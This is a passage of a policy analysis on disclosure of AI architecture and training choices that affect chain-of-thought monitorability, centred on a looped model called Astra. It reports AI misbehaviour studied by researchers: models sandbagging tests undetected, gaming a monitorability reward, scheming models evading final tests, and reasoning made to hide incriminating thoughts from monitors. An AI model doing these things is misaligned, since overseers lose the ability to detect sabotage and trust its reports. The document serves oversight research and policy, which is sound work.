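The accountability argument supports keeping records more strongly than it supports publishing them. A court can order a company to produce confidential design documents, so the documents need to exist but don't need to be public. Publication helps mainly earlier, when a victim or an investigator doesn't yet know there is anything to ask for.

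### Who could act on the information

Publishing a choice doesn't stop a developer from making it. OpenAI released Astra on the same day that it published some of the worst monitorability results any developer has reported. It is also reasonable to ask who would use a public description of a model's architecture. Very few people can use a depth figure, and the EU's AI Office, the regulator with the strongest powers, should already be receiving a high-level description of the architecture in confidence.

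*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives the fullest answer. Cotra works at the evaluator METR but wrote it in a personal capacity, and it covers evidence about loss of control in general, not architecture in particular. One audience for published evidence is other AI companies. Competitors find it legally and socially awkward to share details privately, and attempts to set up a private exchange have run into difficulty, so they learn about each other's work mostly from what they publish. According to Cotra, researchers at these companies read their rivals' system cards for practical guidance, but the cards rarely include enough detail to be as helpful as they could be.

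Outside scientists could use the information too. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from going faster, so Cotra expects that standards they helped write would balance safety and speed differently. They now know too little about what companies do to take part effectively. Publication would also let readers judge the evaluators. If an evaluator visits a company and announces only that its practices are adequate, outsiders can't tell whether the investigation was rigorous or just friendly.

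Cotra is convincing about companies and scientists. Pachocki replied quickly to the outside researchers who criticised Astra, which suggests that developers do listen to such critics. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. A company deciding whether to hold back would want to know whether its rivals were too.

Customers and the general public are less likely to act on these disclosures. A business choosing between two models will look at price and performance, and most users never see the raw reasoning. The company's own staff may be a more important audience. Many of them don't know what other teams are training, and they could cite a published policy if the company broke it.

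Cotra's argument creates one difficulty for this view. Information about a safety practice is useful to a rival only if it is detailed enough for the rival to reproduce the practice. The same level of detail about an architecture would let the rival copy the design, which is why Redwood settles for proxies and redactions. Outsiders would learn that a model was three times as deep as a reference model, but might still not know whether it had loops or more layers. This would alert them to a possible problem but would not always explain a falling score.

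### Whether publication would spread the practice

Disclosure could also encourage the use of less readable architectures, which it was meant to discourage. When a leading company announces that it has adopted one, its rivals learn that the design works at scale and that a respected competitor found the loss of monitorability acceptable. Some people at OpenAI had this worry about the press reports on Astra, but Redwood Research does not discuss it.

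Routine reporting may be riskier than a single announcement. Suppose four companies report depths of 1, 1, 1.2 and 3 times that of a reference model. The company at 3 will get some bad publicity. If nothing else happens to it, the other companies will conclude that 3 is allowed, and a year later that figure may be ordinary in every company's system card.

People who favour publication can reasonably answer the worry about spreading knowledge by pointing out that secrecy didn't prevent it, since academic researchers had publicly described looped models well before Astra. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, traces the sudden alarm over the model to one news report, and an alarming rumour gives rivals a better excuse than the facts would have.

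Publishing figures regularly could also make a gradual increase in depth easier to see. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open-weight models has not grown significantly in recent years, and estimate that doubling it through looping would be equivalent to years of ordinary growth. Because the trend is so flat, even a modest increase would stand out if companies reported it. If they didn't, several companies could gradually increase depth at the same time without knowing that the others were doing so.

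These replies are better at answering the worry that disclosure spreads knowledge than the worry that it gives rivals permission. Whether the company that publishes a figure of 3 sets a precedent depends on what happens next, and most of Redwood's proposal concerns reporting, not consequences. The exception is the policy on trade-offs, if the company commits to something more specific than OpenAI's unstated limit. It could promise in its safety framework not to train a near-frontier model with more than twice the depth of a named open-weight model until outside experts had published their tests. Rivals would then find it harder to cite the company as an excuse for going to three times the depth, and California could penalise the company if it broke its promise.

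## The view that developers should publish test results rather than methods

Davies and Bearman, writing in November 2026 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ask frontier developers to publish a small set of test results regularly. With one exception, they don't ask how a developer built or trained the model. If a company tripled the depth of its models, for example, Davies and Bearman would mostly settle for knowing how much more its monitors miss, without being told about the depth.

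Proponents of this view distinguish measures of monitorability, such as the share of harmful behaviour that gets past a monitor, from measures of what damages it, such as pressure on the chain of thought during training. They prefer the measures of monitorability because outsiders can check them more easily and they bear more directly on how well monitoring works now. Reporting them should also take little extra work, since developers already publish system cards, and it reveals fewer secrets.

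Claims about training are harder to check. If a developer says it never penalised long reasoning, an outsider with the finished model can't rerun the training to find out. But an evaluator working inside the company could examine records of earlier training runs, which is how OpenAI found its accidental grading. Davies and Bearman want evaluators to work inside companies, and this could make claims about training easier to check than they suggest.

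### Five conditions for monitoring

Davies and Bearman describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each of which gives developers something to disclose. If an early condition fails, the later ones hardly matter.

The first step in the chain is that the model writes down its reasoning, and needs to do so for complex tasks. For this step, Davies and Bearman ask that only qualified third parties get access to raw chains of thought and relevant details of the architecture. Developers have reasons not to publish raw reasoning, since rivals could train on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Limited sharing has worked before. In a pilot risk assessment, several developers gave METR access to internal models, including their raw reasoning, under agreed terms.

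The text must also be in readable human language, which Davies and Bearman call naturalness. Developers would report an average legibility rating on the 0-to-4 scale, given by an AI grader calibrated against human ratings. An earlier version of the proposal would have had them report the share of reasoning tokens in human language. The rating is an improvement because reasoning can be unreadable even when every word is English. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* gives the example "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which could easily have passed the earlier test. Emmons and colleagues intended their legibility measure as an early warning, because an AI monitor may still understand text that a person can't follow.

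Next, the text must be faithful. No single test catches every kind of unfaithfulness, so Davies and Bearman want a suite of them:

- Cue-based tests add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning admits to using it.
- Perturbation and necessity tests alter or remove part of the reasoning and check whether performance falls, as it should if the model needed that part.
- Paraphrasing tests reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If performance falls, the exact wording was probably carrying hidden content.

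OpenAI might reasonably object to this part. Guan and colleagues write that the company cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability. For example, a model doing a long multiplication may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that can do basic multiplication can still follow it. Guan and colleagues also think faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure.

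The fourth condition is that a monitor catches harmful behaviour. Developers would report the share that gets past it, and any important differences between the monitor they tested and the one they use in practice. Davies and Bearman do not address whether the monitor reads all the relevant traffic, which is a serious omission. They note that OpenAI thinks its monitoring would probably have caught the attack on Hugging Face if it had been running at the time. An excellent detection score would not have revealed that the monitoring was not running.

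Finally, reading the reasoning must add something to watching the model's actions. Davies and Bearman call the difference uplift.

### An example of uplift

Suppose a developer tests three monitors on 100 sabotage attempts by a model. One monitor is given only the model's actions, one only its reasoning, and one both. The developer sets all three to raise the same number of false alarms, so that none can catch more attempts just by flagging more. It then repeats the test on two possible successors to the model.

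| Model | Caught from actions only | Caught from reasoning only | Caught from both | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 50 | 75 | 90 | 40 |
| Successor A | 70 | 60 | 80 | 10 |
| Successor B | 85 | 75 | 95 | 10 |

Uplift is the number of attempts caught from reasoning and actions together minus the number caught from actions alone. It falls from 40 to 10 with either successor, but for different reasons. Successor A's reasoning has become less informative, and the company now misses twice as many attempts as before. Successor B's reasoning is as useful as before, and uplift fell only because its actions became easier to interpret. A developer that published only uplift would make the two look equally bad, so it is important that Davies and Bearman ask for results from all three monitors, broken down by type of threat.

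*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that in OpenAI's 2025 tests, monitors that saw only the reasoning did surprisingly well compared with those that saw only actions and final outputs, and that monitors with access to everything generally did best. The current model in the table follows that pattern. Successor A is a little more like GPT-6 Astra, whose actions became easier to monitor while its reasoning became less useful.

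### How they chose the indicators

Davies and Bearman began with 21 candidates from the research literature, developers' publications and other sources. They scored each from 1 to 5 on how informative it is, whether there is a validated way to measure it, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily a developer can collect it, and how likely developers are to agree to it. They usually chose the best candidate for each condition, so some rejected candidates scored higher than some they kept.

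| Indicator | Total, out of 25 | Outside verification, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party access to raw reasoning | 22 | 5 |
| Architecture details | 17 | 3 |
| Naturalness | 18 | 4 |
| Faithfulness (three kinds of test) | 19 to 20 | 4 |
| Detection | 19 | 3 |
| Uplift | 16 | 2 |
| Rejected: training pressure on the chain of thought | 12 | 1 |

The scores only partly support the claim that results are easier to verify than methods. Naturalness and faithfulness results score well on verifiability, but architecture details score the same as detection results and higher than uplift results. Training pressure is the clear example of something outsiders can't verify. It also gets the highest possible score for informativeness, because it is the best-documented cause of models hiding their reasoning.

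Two of the five criteria concern what developers would find easy or acceptable. That makes sense for a voluntary scheme, but it means a disclosure loses points because companies would resist it. Architecture details lose the most points this way. Without the score for how likely developers are to agree, architecture would get 15 out of 20, the same as naturalness and detection. Training pressure would still come near the bottom. A government deciding what to require by law would have less reason to deduct points for companies' reluctance.

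Davies and Bearman call their precise rankings indicative because they defined only the top and bottom of each scale, leaving a 2, 3 or 4 to judgement, and because nobody scored the list independently. One author assigned the scores, another reviewed them, and about ten outside researchers commented on the top candidates. A one-point difference shouldn't be used to choose between two candidates.

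### The exception for architecture

Davies and Oliver Guest, who wrote the July version of Davies and Bearman's report, asked for access to the chain of thought and four kinds of test result, but did not ask for architecture details. The November version adds architecture details to the recommendations, although the scores are substantively unchanged. Between the two versions, GPT-6 Astra came out and was reported to use recurrent depth.

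Davies and Bearman explain that a looped model may still write a chain of thought while relying on it less, so the text could create "a false sense of security". This is a substantial concession to people who want developers to disclose their training choices, because outsiders wouldn't need to know the design if test results could reveal every important loss of monitorability.

The concession covers only architecture, and only qualified third parties would see the details. But grading a model's reasoning can also create a false sense of security, by teaching the model to leave incriminating thoughts out of otherwise fluent reasoning. Davies and Bearman's argument for including architecture therefore also supports telling the same third parties about grading.

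As a partial substitute for disclosing methods, supporters of this view want developers to run the faithfulness tests both before and after post-training, the later stages of training that include reinforcement learning. If a model scored well before those stages and badly after them, outsiders would know roughly when the problem arose without learning how the model was trained. They still couldn't tell whether a length penalty or grading was responsible, but they would have good reason to doubt that the architecture was the main cause.

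### What the audit found

Davies and Bearman gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same marks, "partial" for access and architecture, naturalness, faithfulness and detection, and "full" for uplift. A partial mark typically means the company covered only one domain or method, put the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or provided summaries instead of raw data.

They conclude that the full set is feasible because at least one company has reported every indicator. This argument is weaker than it sounds because, for four of the five, no company has yet made the full disclosure that Davies and Bearman want. The audit is encouraging in showing that companies will publish something on every subject, but it doesn't show that any of them would publish a complete set of faithfulness tests or give outsiders the design details.

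The companies received full marks for uplift, the result they have reported most fully, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. It has the lowest verification score of all the chosen indicators.

Outsiders can check published test results only if they can read the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, describes the access that ordinary customers have. Anthropic offers a mode that returns the raw chain of thought, while OpenAI deliberately returns only summaries. Google displays the full reasoning in its own console, but software that calls the model receives only a cryptographic signature. An outside team would therefore need OpenAI's cooperation to repeat the company's reasoning-only test. Access to raw reasoning is by far the most valuable item on Davies and Bearman's list, because without it the published results are little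 easier to verify than a claim about training.

### Reassuring rivals

Published results could also help companies that want to keep their models' reasoning readable but fear losing business if they do. The institute first made this argument in 2025 in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, where Delaney, Guest and Araujo described a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept monitorable architectures, but each might abandon them for fear that a competitor would do so first. Davies and Bearman think shared disclosures would reassure each company that its rivals are still keeping their models' reasoning readable.

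An invented example shows when this would work. Suppose readable reasoning is worth a net $1 billion to a company because it helps staff catch faults early. The company could secretly switch to a cheaper, unreadable design and make an extra $200 million in profit each month until its rivals noticed and switched too. If they took a year to notice, it would gain $2.4 billion and lose $1 billion, so it would switch. If every company published reliable results each quarter, the rivals would notice within three months. The company would then gain only $600 million and still lose $1 billion, so it would do better to keep its models readable.

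If the unreadable design were so much cheaper that the company could gain $500 million a month, even three months of secrecy would earn it $1.5 billion. Quarterly test results would then no longer be enough to stop the company.

The choice of policy depends partly on the size of the monitorability tax. If it is small, companies could voluntarily commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable and publish test results to show that they are complying. If it is larger, a government could require monitorable reasoning from all sufficiently advanced models, or refuse to buy models without it. If a national rule would drive development abroad, countries might need an agreement, probably including the United States and China. Delaney and colleagues recommend publishing test results whatever the size of the tax, and want governments to start building ways to verify compliance.

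Nobody knows how large the tax is, and it takes different forms. It can include the extra compute needed to run a smaller model for longer, and also the benefits a developer forgoes by not training hard against the chain of thought, which is how an earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, used the term. One of the institute's researchers informally asked technical safety researchers how much efficiency an architecture that does without text entirely would add by the time AI reaches human-level generality. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* reports a median guess of a tenfold gain, with enormous variation, and suggests that coordination might fail if the gain is more than about threefold.

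Those guesses have little bearing on a model that loops its layers two or three times. But if they are even roughly right for more radical designs, publishing results would not hold companies back for long. The post also raises the concern that coordination could backfire. If companies held back for a few years and then gave up together, they might put large amounts of computing into the newly permitted designs, and capabilities could jump dangerously. Its author still leans towards trying to preserve readable reasoning.

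None of Davies and Bearman's five indicators measures the tax. Test results show how much monitorability a company has given up but not how much money it saved by doing so, and a government would want to know both before choosing a remedy.

Test results also can't show whether a rival is cheating. Because a falling score doesn't reveal its cause, competitors could mistake the effects of better pretraining for an unreadable architecture and needlessly abandon their own restraint. Pachocki feared this misunderstanding about Astra and tried to prevent it by stating a fact about the design. Any reassurance would be incomplete anyway, because Davies and Bearman focus on American developers. An American company worried about a Chinese competitor would learn nothing about that competitor from other American companies' reports.

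### Whether developers could game the results

A company that has to publish a score has an incentive to improve it, whether or not the model becomes easier to monitor. Davies and Bearman respond by specifying what developers should report but not which test they should run, so there is no fixed test to train for. They also hope that using several indicators will expose a company that improves only one. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, supports this by observing that a model can easily do badly on a single test, but that producing a consistent pattern of false results across many is much harder.

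That reassurance may not last. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform on a test, could do so undetected. Davies and Bearman's indicators would be much less informative about a model that did this without being told to.

Developers can also train for monitorability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewards a model when its reasoning contains a lot of information about what it does next. A model could cheat by copying its final answer into its reasoning, but removing the copied answers hardly affected the gains. On programming tasks, the reasoning more often described the strategy that the program used. On safety tests, the model less often planned to comply with a harmful request and then didn't do so, but the measured influence of its reasoning on its answers did not improve.

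*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) went further by telling a model how a reward of this kind worked and how to exploit it. The model rarely tried. In one case it wrote that stating the answer "yields high MI", referring to mutual information, the quantity being rewarded. These attempts made no meaningful difference to the average score. The result is encouraging, but the experiment used an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, and only 500 training steps.

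If training aimed at monitorability works, developers should probably use it. But it means grading the chain of thought, the practice that critics most want developers to disclose. Under Davies and Bearman's proposal, a company could grade the reasoning and publish the higher score without disclosing the grading. Readers who see a score improve need to know whether the developer trained for it. Yet this training came last among Davies and Bearman's 21 candidates, with 11 points, because outsiders can't verify it and developers consider it sensitive.

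### Whether anyone could compare them

Davies and Bearman would let each company choose its own tests, which makes the tests harder to game but also makes the results harder to compare. They say their framework could be standardised, and for detection they ask for shared types of threat. But as long as each company chooses its own methods, a rival can't tell whether a better score reflects a more monitorable model or an easier test. Companies are supposed to get reassurance from each other's results, and for that they need to know which it is.

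A badly chosen metric can even rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tried several measures on two models, one of which was already known to be more faithful. One measured how much a model's answers changed when the researchers removed its reasoning. It showed a statistically significant difference between the models but ranked the less faithful one higher. A company that relied on this measure could honestly report that faithfulness had improved when it had got worse. Davies and Bearman's suite would reduce this risk, because other tests would probably give a different result.

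Shared datasets would make companies' results easier to compare, but not fully comparable. Guan and colleagues sometimes score only the problems where a hint worked, so two companies using their method could start with the same 500 questions and score their models on different ones. An outside organisation would produce much more useful comparisons if it tested every company's models with the same monitor and published which questions it used. Davies and Bearman want an independent organisation or embedded evaluators to repeat their audit with deeper access, which would be a good start.

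### Results that come too late

Davies and Bearman suggest reporting every quarter or with each new model. A company will already have paid for its architecture by then, as Redwood Research and others have argued. Tests may also miss a problem in the first model that has it.

One participant in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* suggests that a new architecture might add little to what a model can do without chain of thought (CoT) at first, but make that capability grow faster from one model to the next. Suppose that the no-CoT time horizon of a company's standard models doubles with each generation, from 4 minutes to 8, 16 and 32, while with the new architecture it triples, from 4 minutes to 12, 36 and 108. The first model's result is the same under either design, and the second model's could be attributed to an unusually good training run. By the time the difference is obvious,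 the company may have built several years of work around the architecture.

Davies and Bearman's proposal would be particularly slow to reveal this because its indicators don't include no-CoT capability, even though that capability rose sharply with Astra. A company could report it as easily as uplift, and it would be a more informative addition than another test of whether the prose is readable.

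Test results do have an advantage in arguments inside a company. The post that opened the discussion proposed that companies should not use a model internally if it could carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. Its author thinks both sides should accept this rule, since anyone who believes that grading or latent reasoning is harmless should be able to show that in tests. The author also expects that clear evidence of harm would make it easier to remove a design from the next model. Colleagues who want to keep a cheaper architecture are unlikely to give it up over a theoretical worry.

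The critic replies that tests cover only misbehaviour that researchers already know to look for. The critic would prefer companies to publish results for the models they use internally, rather than have to reach a pass mark. A third party would check the methods and unredacted data, and companies would make a separate agreement about architecture. Without a pass mark, companies would have less to gain by skewing the tests, and could include experimental tests too unreliable for deciding whether a model is safe to use.

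## The view that design details should go to auditors and regulators, not the public

Redwood Research disagrees with Davies and Bearman about what developers should publish, but both would let some outsiders see a model's design in confidence. Others would rely on confidential review for nearly everything about how a developer builds a model, so the public would get an independent expert's conclusions but no account of the architecture or the training rewards.

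Nobody has set out this whole position, which combines two objections to public disclosure with proposals for audits. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI raised the objections after the Astra story broke. He said that publishing a technique helps rivals copy it, and that readable reasoning is too fragile to be worth building rules around. The audit proposals come from people who accept only some of what Achiam thinks.

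### Spreading the technique

Achiam would neither confirm nor deny that Astra used recurrent depth, and objected to the reporting itself. He thinks anyone who publishes a method for training or running frontier models should expect to accelerate "frontier capability diffusion", in which other developers catch up sooner. He believes such a disclosure should be debated intensely in private first, and made only if the public interest in it is extraordinary.

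The worry about spreading a technique is especially reasonable when it makes models harder to oversee as well as cheaper, since its spread then does harm in two ways. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found the Astra story extremely concerning. He expected other companies to discover the technique soon and thought they might not prioritize monitorability over efficiency.

Researchers had been writing about looped transformers for years, and anybody could read how Geiping and colleagues built theirs. But rivals didn't know whether the design worked in a frontier model, and that information is valuable. Suppose a rival thinks looping has a 20% chance of working at full scale, a serious trial would cost $100 million, and success would save $300 million. The expected saving is only $60 million, so the rival doesn't run the trial. If OpenAI then confirms that its best model uses loops,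 the rival might raise its estimate to 80%. The expected saving is now $240 million, well above the cost of the trial, even though OpenAI has revealed nothing about how to make looping work.

Achiam is right that a disclosure can spread a technique that is already in the open literature, but most of this harm happens when the news first gets out. After The Information's story, a rival might already have put the chance at 70%, which is enough to justify the trial, so official confirmation would have changed little. Rivals still lacked practical knowledge, such as which layers to repeat and how to keep training stable. Outsiders need very little of that knowledge to ask whether monitoring has got worse. The diffusion argument is therefore a good reason to keep the practical details secret, but a much weaker reason to keep withholding the basic fact once it has leaked.

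The trade-secret argument is also weak for the other training choices. When Anthropic disclosed its accidental grading, rivals learned mainly how to avoid a mistake. Formulas for penalising long reasoning are already in published papers. The difficult case is a new architecture that nobody outside the company suspects, because revealing that the company uses it would give away the valuable secret.

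Somebody also has to decide when the public interest is extraordinary, and if a company debates this in private, the decision falls to employees of a business that profits from secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety-relevant information. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. An outsider can't tell which reason applies to a particular omission, but an auditor who had seen the missing material often could.

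### Whether readable reasoning deserves protection

Achiam also called chain-of-thought interpretability "so fragile as to be an unacceptable backstop for long-term AI safety". He thought the effort to protect it had been worthwhile, but he didn't want to make human-legible reasoning a principle, because he thought any strategy that depends on it would eventually fail. If he is right, a rule about legibility would focus everyone's attention on something they will lose anyway.

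There are good reasons to expect readable reasoning to be fragile. Developers adopted written reasoning because it made models better at hard tasks, and its value to overseers was a lucky side effect. Once a model can do the same work without writing out its reasoning, developers lose their commercial reason to keep it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon agreed with Achiam and argued that models must remain monitorable, by whatever means. He predicted that within a year, monitors that read a model's internal activity would be at least as good as those that read its chain of thought. He added that this was not the position of OpenAI's alignment team.

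Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that eventual failure is no reason to break something early if it is useful now and has no replacement. Achiam answered that the technique was fundamentally unsound, and that coordinating everyone around something so brittle was about the worst strategy he could imagine. Shavit disagreed, pointing to a body of research, much of it from OpenAI, on how to measure how far people can rely on it.

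Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, strongly rejected the idea that interpretability makes readable reasoning unnecessary. He called the chain of thought "our best current tool" for safety and said that losing it would be a major tragedy. He was not very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he feared a gradual move towards many loops.

Greenblatt disputed roon's forecast and did not expect strong, working interpretability within a year. He wrote that monitors that read internal activity might outperform chain-of-thought monitors by then, but only because the chain of thought would have lost nearly all its value. He also found it "spooky" to depend on one AI to decode another's opaque internal states.

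Shavit, Nanda and Greenblatt make a convincing case for keeping readable reasoning as long as it works. Achiam may still be right about the long term, but that matters less for disclosure than for a ban. A permanent ban on certain architectures would tie developers to a technique that might stop being useful, whereas a duty to announce a loss of monitorability would not. People who rely on a fragile safeguard also have more need to know when it weakens. Given Achiam and roon's argument, the rule should refer to monitorability, because one that mentioned only the legibility of the chain of thought would become obsolete along with it and wouldn't cover whatever overseers used next.

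### Audits and safety bars

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who has since joined OpenAI, thought the panic over Astra showed the need for regulation, because people were trying to settle complicated technical claims on social media with almost no reliable information. He compared this to arguing about companies' finances in frantic posts instead of reading their audited accounts. Ball wants the law to require that independent, safety-minded experts scrutinise the architectural decisions of OpenAI and other developers, and report "their candid beliefs" to the government and the public.

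Under Ball's proposal, the design would stay confidential, but the expert's opinion of it would be public. An auditor who had examined Astra could have announced that the architecture explained little of the fall in monitorability, or that it explained half. Either finding would have answered the main question that OpenAI's system card left open, without showing rivals how to copy the design.

Pachocki proposes that companies' voluntary safety frameworks evolve into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. These enforcers could stop a developer from going ahead, whereas Ball's auditors would report their opinion of a design. Pachocki does not specify the bars, so it isn't clear whether a developer could fail one by choosing an architecture that is hard to monitor.

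OpenAI adopted part of this programme as policy three days later. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called on Congress to pass mandatory requirements for frontier AI, including independent assessment. Lehane also endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature, two of which deal with outside assessment. SB 813 would create a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency. OpenAI would prefer federal rules, partly so that the same standards cover assessors' security and their access to highly sensitive information.

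### Assessing the training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that it isn't enough for auditors to test the finished model. Apollo is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. In its view, a scheming model can escape detection in final tests only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for people to understand. A training choice that makes reasoning harder to read therefore makes those tests less reliable.

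Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment:

- In a checkpoint evaluation, the assessor tests versions of the model saved during training, in case a worrying tendency appears partway through and then disappears from view.
- In a data inspection, the assessor examines what went into the training, including the tasks, the rewards and the model's attempts.
- In a process review, the developer hands over a record of what it noticed during training and how it responded.

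The process review is the most relevant to disclosure. Suppose a developer sees alarming statements in a model's reasoning and trains it on some nicer-looking examples, then does the same a month later when new alarming statements appear. Each response may be sensible, and the developer can truthfully say that no grader ever scored the chain of thought. But Apollo argues that after enough rounds, this becomes hard to distinguish from training directly against the reasoning. A test of the finished model might show only that its reasoning looked fine.

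Process reviews should also be easier to arrange than data inspections, because a developer could hand over a partly redacted log. The log would be hard to interpret, though, since nobody knows how much of this indirect pressure is acceptable. For data inspections, Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, whose secrets matter less, or with the data used between two nearby checkpoints that behave very differently.

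Apollo intends to conduct such assessments itself, so it has a stake in the idea. Its proposal also covers only post-training. The assessments could reveal length penalties and grading, but developers choose a model's architecture much earlier, so that choice would need a separate review.

### What outsiders can see now

The nearest thing to an industry-wide audit so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR doesn't mention architecture in its summary of what it received.

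METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential facts could be made public, and then published a joint report that the companies had no right to approve. This improved on earlier arrangements, in which METR had to submit some reports for approval. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could drop out without METR announcing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company did.

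Outside this pilot, each developer sets its own conditions. Google DeepMind may share raw reasoning if a particular safety question justifies it. OpenAI sometimes has outsiders review its methods and evidence instead of running the tests themselves. It says this approach suits large worst-case experiments, which need infrastructure that few organisations outside the big laboratories have.

Anthropic now gives evaluators deeper access than any other developer discussed here. On October 15 it announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team access like that of its own employees. The team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. But Anthropic has not guaranteed evaluators the details of its architectures, because it worries about accidental leaks.

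Apollo explains that an architecture is harder to protect than secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data or millions of chains of thought. A developer can let assessors study bulk data on its own machines and limit how much they can copy out. But an architecture may take only a few sentences to describe, and network controls can't stop assessors from remembering it. The usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement.

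Evaluators do take precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. But attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models, and in May had tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, though it considered both near misses.

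Anthropic's worry about leaks is reasonable but easy to exaggerate. A company's own researchers already know the architecture, and six more people add little to the number who could leak it. The Information attributed its account of Astra to a person with knowledge of the model's development, and there is no sign that an evaluator was involved. The more specific danger is that METR works with several competing companies, so a careless remark could reach a rival directly. A company could reduce that risk by telling only one or two members of the team.

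### Whether the auditors are independent

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

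The companies METR assesses have also given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic's own criteria for an independent evaluator include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Free use of expensive models doesn't guarantee a favorable assessment, but losing it would make an evaluator's other work harder.

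METR acknowledges that this affects its judgement. In the pilot, it objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were not solidly defensible or very relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons would be a serious limitation here, because people who worry about a race towards unreadable models mostly want to know which company is furthest ahead.

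Still, METR's dependence on companies hasn't stopped it from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, a company could still end the relationship after a disagreement, and AB 1405's standards of independence would not by themselves prevent that.

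### Whether they have enough time

Apollo had three days with Astra, and UK AISI ran out of time to finish its tests. An assessor with so little time is unlikely to work out why monitorability fell, even with full access to the design. Outside reviewers' time with other models has ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days.

Apollo proposes assessing a training run while it is happening, so that the assessment doesn't delay the release. Embedded evaluators could do this, and could also learn about a new architecture while it was still a prototype. That would give them a much better chance to object than a system card gives the public.

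The results can still reach the public late. METR's review of the August report covered models as they stood on July 15, but METR didn't publish it until November 5, nearly four months later. In that time, a developer could have finished one model with a new architecture and started training the next.

### What they may publish

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can still require redactions. Both were true of the first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic applied Achiam's argument,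 saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic had promised to ask reviewers who saw the redacted text whether the redactions were appropriate. These protections are useful because readers at least know that something is missing and that somebody outside the company has seen it.

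The August risk report shows what such a reader can contribute. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A developer could easily write a similar sentence about monitorability, such as "we do not believe the architecture caused a substantial decline", when its private estimate ranged from no effect to a large one. The public would never learn how uncertain the developer was unless somebody had read both versions.

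Cotra objects more fundamentally that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because the science of loss-of-control risk has no settled methods and companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly check. An accountant can compare a company's books with established rules, but an AI auditor who calls a model adequately monitorable is giving a personal judgement, which readers can't assess without seeing the evidence.

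This is a strong objection to confidential judgments about how much risk is acceptable, but not to confidential checks of fact. A competent auditor could determine today whether a model has loops, whether a grader saw its reasoning, and whether the company trained a comparison model before ruling out architecture as a cause. After Astra, those answers would have been more useful than another opinion about whether the model was safe.

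### Who acts on a bad finding

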